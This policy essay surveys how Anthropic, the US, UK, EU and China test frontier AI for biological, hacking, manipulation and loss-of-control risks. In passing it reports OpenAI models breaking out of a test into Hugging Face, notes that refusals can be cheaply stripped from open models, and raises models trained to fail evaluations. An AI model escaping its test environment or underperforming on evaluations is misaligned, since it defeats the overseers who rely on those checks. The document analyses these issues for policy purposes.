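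Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Expert testers found that the model struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice.

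By October, Anthropic was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as having reached CB-1. About 17 months earlier, similar concerns had led the company to add safeguards to Opus 4, then its most capable model.

In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead of Fable 5.2, the public version with strong biology safeguards.

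Anthropic has been less sure of these judgements than "below CB-2" implies. It called its verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then updated the threshold for new weapons in August. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on tests run by people, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. The decision therefore depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and Anthropic, which asks for those opinions, can also change the threshold.

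*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between the existing two, based on which obstacles a model has removed for someone trying to make a weapon. This would be an improvement because it would let outsiders see what prompted the protections that Anthropic already adds before it judges that a model has crossed CB-2.

### Foresight or a costly misordering

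The argument for monitoring early is that defences take a long time to build. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A legislature can't pass such a law and get every supplier to comply in the few months before open models match a new closed one. Safeguards on closed models provide some of that time, but the AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove the refusals from an open model. Another argument for early monitoring is that o3 passed the virology test at least five years before most of the experts expected.

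Critics answer that governments and companies prioritise the least certain danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues found the existing research immature and often speculative, and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. Since then, the largest laboratory trial has found no significant effect on its core tasks, while AI-assisted hacking has become a daily problem for organisations. Biology nevertheless has some of the strongest safeguards. Expert time spent on it was not available for other kinds of harm, and the institute often found it much easier to get models to help with those.

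The precautions also hinder medical research. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. Questions about such work can look just like questions about poisons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, after roughly two months, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block virology and toxicology work that could also help an attacker.

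A decade without a large human-caused epidemic would reveal little about whether precautions work. Defenders will say that the precautions prevented an attack, which would leave no trace, while critics will say that nobody was going to manage one anyway. At the experts' estimate of 0.3% risk a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and at 1.5% a year it is 86%. Judging the precautions will require smaller measures, such as how many suspicious DNA orders suppliers refuse and how novices do in repeated trials.

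The critics are right about some of the restrictions, as Anthropic's retreat suggests, but their case against early testing is much weaker. Testing doesn't stop anyone from doing biology, and the institute still tested models for hacking over the same period. Testing also has to start early to be useful. Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after their first session. If a government waited for a frightening result before ordering a similar trial, it would get its answer at about the time open models caught up.

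## What governments test for and what they leave out

Executive Order 14409, the American order that has shaped testing since June 2026, sorts AI models only by how well they hack, even though biological weapons are on almost every official list of AI dangers. Britain also measures whether models can change people's minds, the European Union expects companies to check for harmful manipulation, and China tests what chatbots write about politics before the public can use them. These choices affect which abilities anyone measures, which experts governments hire and which models are released late.

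### The American list, 2023 to May 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For example, a model could make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, or escape human control by deceiving people.

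There were no agreed tests for most of these capabilities in 2023, so the order used computing power as a substitute. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and share the results of their own safety tests. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance, those results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication, and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". That last phrase was broad enough to cover both rigging an election and routine actions such as adjusting a thermostat. It was the closest the order came to making companies report on political manipulation, though another part dealt with labelling AI-made images and text.

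The order only required companies to report, so it did not hold back any models. Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omitted escape from human control, the third example in Biden's order. The word "demonstrable" helps explain the omission, since it excludes any risk that testers can't yet produce in a laboratory, however large. A year later OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, which could count as a demonstration of the omitted risk.

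The department also told CAISI to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. This comparison measured political content but did not measure whether the models could persuade anyone.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that companies often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators can test them in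 classified settings. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The new agreements cover hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to The Guardian's *US and Tech Firms Strike Deal to Review AI Models* (2026). Four weeks later Trump signed an order that gave the central role to a different agency and reduced the three areas to one.

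### Section 3 of the June order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Most of it concerns protecting government computers. Section 3 deals with new models and works like this:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA create a classified process for measuring how well AI models hack. They set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
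2. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
3. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered.
4. If the model does count, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
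5. The company and the government choose those "trusted partners" together. The stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order then rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The wording of the second step leaves it unclear whether the director decides only where the threshold lies or also which models have crossed it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, read it as including individual models. The list of people the director must consult oddly omits the Commerce Department, although its CAISI had more experience testing unreleased models than any other civilian office in Washington. Commerce has a say in the design of the process through NIST, but not necessarily in the director's decision.

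A developer can refuse to hand over a model but can't refuse the label, which rests on a test the developer may never see. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, makes this point in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order itself attaches no penalty to the label. But a company that refused access after the NSA labelled it would be taking quite a risk with an administration that had already blacklisted Anthropic.

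An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. Trump refused to sign it hours before the planned ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying a release. That is true only if the government's review runs alongside checks the company would do anyway. The 30 days also end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer.

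The order's hiring provisions matched its list. They directed the federal personnel office to expand recruitment of information cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, but did not include biologists or psychologists. O'Brien, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the cyber hiring but wanted a wider range of specialists. He also proposed a reserve of experts who already have security clearances, because clearances take too long to arrange in an emergency.

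### After the 60 days

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to read it. An official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

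On 4 August officials showed companies the framework but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so what the public knows comes from attendees' memories. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but explains neither term. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and logs record who does. Officials from several offices take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

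That last request weakens Sacks's argument. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, since a model can change a lot in its last weeks of training. But a company that waits that long has less of its own work left to do during the review.

The reported definition also seems broader than the order. Section 3 mentions only hacking, while "national security risks" could include biology or almost anything else. One person familiar with the framework described the definition to Axios as "you know what I mean". A large company with staff in Washington can call someone to ask what it covers. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller ones that weren't invited had to guess whether it applied to them.

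Open models are exempt, and the framework reportedly adds that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption seems strange because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, which makes reviewing it before release more valuable than it is for a closed model. Including open models would still do little about Chinese ones, since their developers will not give the NSA early access. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that limiting the use of Chinese models in America is a separate dispute.

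American officials can at least test a Chinese model after its release. On 23 July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether the model can turn it into a complete working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

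A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), on 9 September, found another gap in the final framework, which had no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release, such as the harm at Hugging Face. Congress had passed no law on this, and state laws did not cover such a case. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September, or when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Conner asked, among other questions, whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

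### Models that came out late

The government held back models before the framework existed. The export order of 12 June took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the public waited at least twelve days.

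Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order. Without public rules, it says, a president could approve one company's model and block a rival's, or give his own party early access before an election. The think tank leans Democratic, and its worst cases are hypothetical. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with disclosure and a right to go to court.

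The GPT-5.6 episode is the best evidence for this argument, because OpenAI itself said why the launch was limited. OpenAI could legally have refused, so "licensing" overstates the law, but a sensible company would act much as if it needed a license.

### Should the NSA decide?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it. No qualified outsider is in a position to notice a flaw in the benchmark. The article proposes having the evaluation standards checked by research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. The article also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner,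 because early access to the best hacking model is valuable and nobody outside knows how to qualify. An extra check would take time, and the 30-day period is already short.

The NSA also has a stake in the models it judges, because having a new model for a month before other outsiders get it would help the agency break into foreign networks. It already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos under special arrangements, according to Defense One (2026), despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits are in the unpublished framework.

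The order also never mentions surveillance, privacy or civil liberties. Biden's order was slightly better on this. It told agencies to track the personal information they bought from data brokers, but exempted information used for national security. An order about hacking can reasonably leave surveillance to another document, but the memorandum Trump signed three days later did not specify which surveillance is unlawful.

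The scheme also misses a company's best model if the company keeps it for its own research, because the access period counts back from a planned release. O'Brien wanted the benchmark to cover such models because companies use their strongest systems internally long before they sell them. His colleague Theo Bearman wanted the threshold to reflect biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research as well as hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme fails if a major developer declines to take part.

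The main argument for the order is speed. After Mythos Preview, officials could establish that hacking was a danger without a long inquiry, and the NSA already had people who could assess it. A voluntary scheme could start in 60 days, while a law could take years. Adding biology and manipulation to the test would have taken longer, and CAISI was already testing for biology elsewhere. Secrecy is also useful, because a company could train its model on published questions or teach it to fail them, and a published threshold would show attackers which abilities worried the NSA.

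This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a poor reason to withhold which subjects count or who can be a trusted partner, because telling companies those things would not help an attacker. The case for a short list is also weaker in December than it was in June, because officials have had six months to add to the list.

### Britain: the longest list and the least power

The UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, human influence and the strength of safeguards among the things AISI tests. It also describes the institute as working closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies.

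In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute continued its research on persuasion, although the subject comes close to free speech and the change could easily have ended the work. Its big persuasion experiments appeared after the change. Because it kept studying influence, the institute still has a team that can run randomised trials on thousands of people, which is a very different skill from building a mock company network.

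AISI can't delay a model's release. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his plans for AI on 30 November 2026, he promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention one on frontier models.

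So AISI depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. OpenAI was evidently cooperating by 1 December, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. But AISI has a serious weakness if it can lose access to its two most important developers' models in a month, and testing for more capabilities wouldn't fix that.

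The institute does seem to influence ministers. On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs, one of whom, Liam Byrne, posted the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for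 global action*).

The passages Burnham read are a judgement by well-informed people rather than a test result. The passages are about loss of human control, which was on Biden's list but is absent from Trump's order. AISI had tested for autonomous behaviour for years, so its staff could form a view on the subject and had a reason to raise it.

Burnham responded quickly. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It also cited £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers report incidents quickly and independent experts can check how they manage risk. AISI already does such checks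 when companies let it. Burnham also told the MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, so cyber defence was competing for the same money.

### The European Union: companies do the measuring

The EU's AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet those duties. It specifies four risks:

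- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code describes the last as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. That covers an influence operation before an election, and also an AI adviser that misleads a minister, which hardly any test is designed to measure. An early draft also named large-scale discrimination, but the final version leaves companies to consider that for themselves.

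Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation for the Commission, three months after it had dropped persuasion from its own safety framework.

Companies must test each model for the four risks and send the written results to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it goes on sale. They don't need permission to release it. The office needs enough expertise to tell a thorough assessment from a thin one, and its spending closely follows the list of risks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for each of the four risks, plus one for wider social harms and one for software to test AI agents. The equivalent in the US order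 was a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

The Commission could do little to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper these are the clearest powers any Western authority has over a frontier model. The Commission can act on manipulation as well as hacking, and a company can challenge its decisions in court.

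Providers must also report serious incidents, which Washington's framework reportedly doesn't require. The code's deadlines range from two to fifteen days, with the shortest for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI "systems", meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. A company whose unreleased model breaks into someone's network could therefore dispute whether any product was involved.

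Manipulation is likely to be the hardest of the four to enforce. Checking a company's claim might take another trial with thousands of people. The AI Office would then have to decide how many points of opinion change are too many, because the code gives no figure.

### China: political content first

China requires chatbots to be tested before release only on what they write. Since August 2023, any public AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules require its output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity.

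A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with violations of core socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, breaches of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of another set on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

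In American and British capability evaluations, CAISI and AISI often ask for a model without its safeguards, to find out what it can do. Chinese officials instead test the finished product with its filters on, to find out whether the filters work, so a model could pass every question and still be very good at hacking or producing propaganda.

The process delays products. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions. An employee of one company said that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its competitors what they had done, and passed on its second attempt after months. Officials had registered 302 services by the end of that year. Companies have to hire people to write questions, update lists of banned keywords and review answers.

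China's guidance is much broader than its compulsory tests. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could find and exploit software flaws automatically. This wording is close to that of Biden's order. The framework also covers models that copy themselves or try to take control from humans. A separate category of "cognitive" risks includes fake news, social media bots that set the public agenda, and interference in other countries' social order. The 2024 technical standard likewise tells companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication and weapons, but sets no test for any of them.

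Some Chinese researchers do run such tests. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, proposed a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and large-scale persuasion. In the laboratory's first results, no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed the one for hacking. This is roughly the closest Chinese equivalent to AISI's work, but no company has to take part, and crossing a red line carries no automatic penalty.

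### The lists side by side

The table covers what each authority has publicly said it tests for or requires companies to assess. For China, "guidance" means an official framework names the risk but no mandatory test measures it.

| Capability | US order, 2023 | CAISI | US order, 2026 | UK AISI | EU code | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it sets the threshold | Yes | Yes | Guidance |
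| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Guidance |
| Escape from human control | Yes | Not named | No | Yes | Yes | Guidance |
| Persuasion and manipulation | One vague phrase | Propaganda in Chinese models | No | Yes | Yes | Guidance; compulsory tests of political content |
| Code-breaking | Not named | Not named | Possibly, in the secret benchmark | Not named | Not named | Not named |
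| Mass document analysis | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A government that tests for more capabilities isn't necessarily better able to stop a model's release. Among the Western authorities, AISI measures the most capabilities but has no power to block a release. The United States has the shortest list in force, yet it is the only one known to have held back frontier models in 2026. It used an export order and a private request, neither of which depended on the list. Predicting whether a model will be delayed therefore requires looking at officials' current worries as well as their published lists.

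Code-breaking was not on the public lists when it first caused alarm. If OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed the weaknesses they found in existing encryption, no published test in any of these places would clearly have revealed those weaknesses. AISI and the AI Office could add such a test fairly cheaply, but attackers would learn from a public score when to start trying, so it might be better to keep the results secret for a time.

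No list includes mass document analysis. The EU restricts some uses of it elsewhere in the AI Act, which bans social scoring and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. But the Act exempts systems that governments use solely for national security, including those at the intelligence agencies with the most documents to analyze.

Testing this capability would be easy. Researchers could hide 100 planted messages about a fictional smuggling ring in a public archive of half a million emails, then ask a model to find them. They would count how many of the messages the model found, how many innocent people it flagged, and what the search cost. Repeating the test on each new model would show whether false alarms were falling fast enough to change what an agency could do with its files. AISI could run the test with its current staff, and nobody would need a security clearance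 to read the results.

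## Why governments notice some capabilities before others

Ease of measurement doesn't explain which capabilities governments monitor. In 2023, governments began testing whether AI helps with biological weapons, even though those tests are expensive and hard to interpret. No government is known to run a public test of mass document analysis, which would be cheap.

### Six explanations

Each of these conditions could plausibly affect how soon a government notices a capability, or whether it keeps watching:

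- An agency already owns the problem, so someone can judge a warning and has a budget to act on it.
- The capability has a clear test, which makes the result hard to dispute.
- The state itself is the target, and officials take threats to their own networks personally.
- A striking event occurs and forces busy people to look.
- The state wants the capability and learns what it can do by shopping for it.
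- Monitoring is politically contested, which should delay or end it.

The table gives a judgement on whether each condition held, mainly in Britain and the United States.

| Condition | Document analysis | Persuasion | Political manipulation | Hacking and code-breaking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency owns it | Yes, as a user | No | Yes; in the US, until 2025 | Yes | Yes |
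| Clear test | Possible, but none published | Yes, but slow | No | Yes | For knowledge only |
| State is the target | No | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Striking event | No | No | Yes | Yes, in 2026 | No |
| State wants it | Yes | Unclear | Some states | Yes | Banned by treaty |
| Contested | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, in the US | Little | Little |
| What happened | Early use, no public monitoring | Britain measured it early; Washington did not | Washington watched, then cut back | Tests from 2023, urgency in 2026 | Tests from 2023, ahead of any demonstration |

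Hacking and code-breaking fit all six explanations, so they don't help much in choosing between them. Biological weapons are more informative because governments tested for this capability early, even though no striking event had occurred, they did not want the capability for themselves, and they had no clear test of laboratory work, the part that matters most. Apart from the biodefence staff they already had, the most likely reason is the size of the possible harm, which none of the six explanations includes.

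Agencies buy a capability because they want it, but that doesn't explain why anyone monitors it. An intelligence agency has the expertise to evaluate its document tools, but it also needs to be monitored itself. It has strong reason to find out how well the tools work and little reason to let outsiders count the false alarms.

Persuasion fits this explanation least well. No agency was responsible for it and no event forced governments to address it, but Britain's AISI measured it anyway because it had been set up as a general testing body and was free to study influence. American officials could have paid for the same experiments.

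The best evidence on how political conflict affects monitoring comes from the United States, where in 2025 a dispute over free speech led a new administration to close or cut the offices watching foreign influence operations. The operations continued and remained as hard to measure. China, by contrast, makes companies test for political content. Its ruling party sees such content as a threat to itself, already employs censors, and allows no public argument about the matter.

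With six explanations and only five cases, almost any pattern would fit some combination of explanations. Comparing one capability across countries or years is safer than counting the yeses in a column. Those comparisons suggest that the most important factor in whether governments start monitoring is having a body with the staff and freedom to look, and that when they stop, political conflict matters most.

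### Windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained how issues reach governments by describing three largely separate "streams": problems that people want solved, policies that experts have already developed, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A government is most likely to act when the three come together in a brief "policy window".

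*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a problem gets noticed. Indicators are statistics that show it growing. Feedback comes from existing government programmes. A focusing event is a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws attention to it. Kingdon thought problems often needed a focusing event, because officials can ignore a worsening statistic for years.

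AI hacking followed this pattern. AISI had the indicators, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking ability throughout 2025 and improved markedly in February 2026. But Washington officials became alarmed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Five weeks later Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, called it "a watershed moment for all of us", MeriTalk reported. Some policies were ready too, including voluntary testing agreements and a plan to replace old encryption.

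The Mythos Preview announcement only partly fits the strict definition of a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote *During Disaster*, defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of future harm. The harm must be concentrated in a particular place or community, and officials and the public must learn of the event at nearly the same time. The announcement was sudden and alarming, but the flaws were in software that almost everyone uses, and specialists had watched the trend for a year.

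DeLeo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about COVID-19, which dominated Congress's agenda even though experts had expected a pandemic and it struck everywhere. They add that indicators can have the same effect as a sudden disaster if they accumulate fast enough. This fits AI hacking in 2026 fairly well, since models exceeded AISI's estimates twice in a few months.

Some shocking events change policy, but many don't. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get just as much attention but seldom change policy, because each side promotes its own account of the problem. The false video about James Talarico faced the same obstacle. Americans already disagreed about whether officials should have any part in policing political speech, and both sides could cite another fake to support their position.

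Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that the response also depends on how the people concerned with an issue are organised. Software makers and security firms already had staff and lobbyists when Mythos Preview appeared. People whom an algorithm wrongly flags as suspicious usually don't know it, so they can't organise. Mass document analysis may therefore never produce a focusing event unless someone leaks the records.

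*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews the idea of a "policy monopoly", which also fits this case. A small group controls both how people understand an issue and where decisions about it are made, and policy barely changes until outsiders find another place to argue. American intelligence agencies have something close to a policy monopoly on document analysis. They can present it as a way to save analysts' time, and most of the discussion is classified. Anthropic's lawsuits took part of the argument to court, but the judges ruled on narrower questions.

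Signé also discusses research that describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that can influence which problems governments see and which solutions they choose. Officials learned about the weaknesses in existing encryption because AI companies told them. A company has less reason to volunteer bad news about a use that its customers pay for. Governments can also discourage these warnings. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* argues that Anthropic could hardly give officials a frank picture of what was coming while the government formally labelled it a security risk.

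Public concern has only a limited effect on what governments notice. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether discussion of AI on social media preceded attention from Congress. According to Signé, it did when the discussion was about the economy but not when it was about ethics, which includes most arguments about surveillance and manipulation.

However, an earlier experiment by Schiff (2023) and a co-author found that state legislators were as interested in AI ethics as in AI economics. Legislators who received a story engaged 34% more than a control group, and those who received expert information engaged 28% more. "Engaged" meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which takes almost no effort. Legislators may listen to an ethical argument if someone brings it to them but not go looking for one online, which would reconcile the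 findings.

### Who in government already uses AI

Officials learn what AI can do partly by using it, and in the United States the military has had the most practice. As of early 2025, the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, although its share of federal information technology spending had historically been less than half.

Civilian departments have old computers, scattered records and slow purchasing rules. Their staff have little to gain from trying something new and can expect blame if it fails. Adoption was growing, and the number of AI uses they disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. But the departments that deal with consumers, schools and benefit claimants still had less experience with AI than the Pentagon, so they were less likely to spot a new problem or recognise a bad answer from a supplier.

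Congress is in a worse position. Beth Noveck (2025), an expert on digital government, told a House committee that Congress lacks the staff, time and analytical capacity to do its constitutional job. Funding for the legislative branch had grown by only 8% in a decade, and more than a quarter of the budget went to the Capitol Police and building renovation.

Governments that adopt AI slowly find it harder to notice its capabilities, but they can compensate by hiring people to look for them. AISI, which is part of a civilian department, found out about AI persuasion before anyone else in the British government had to deal with it. A department that waits to adopt AI also risks buying it in a hurry after a crisis, with less time to test it.

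### What 272 experts put first

Official lists depend on which agencies exist and what they worry about, so it helps to compare them with the views of people outside government. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

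The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming business as usual and again assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five came out as the most severe:

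| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | On Western governments' lists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Partly |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | No |

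The experts and the governments agree about weapons and hacking but disagree about the race between developers and the concentration of power. Testing a model would not reveal either of these last two risks, because both depend on what companies and states do with the model. Governments could also end up with too much power themselves, so they are poorly placed to put concentration of power on their own lists of risks. Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking, a fraction of what worried the experts.

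When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns out of all 24, the most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), and a category that combined disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). The third category is so broad that we can't tell how many of those people were thinking of mass document analysis and how many of propaganda. Persuasion is also part of another category, "dangerous capabilities", along with deception and weapons design, so we can't use the study to rank persuasion or document analysis separately.

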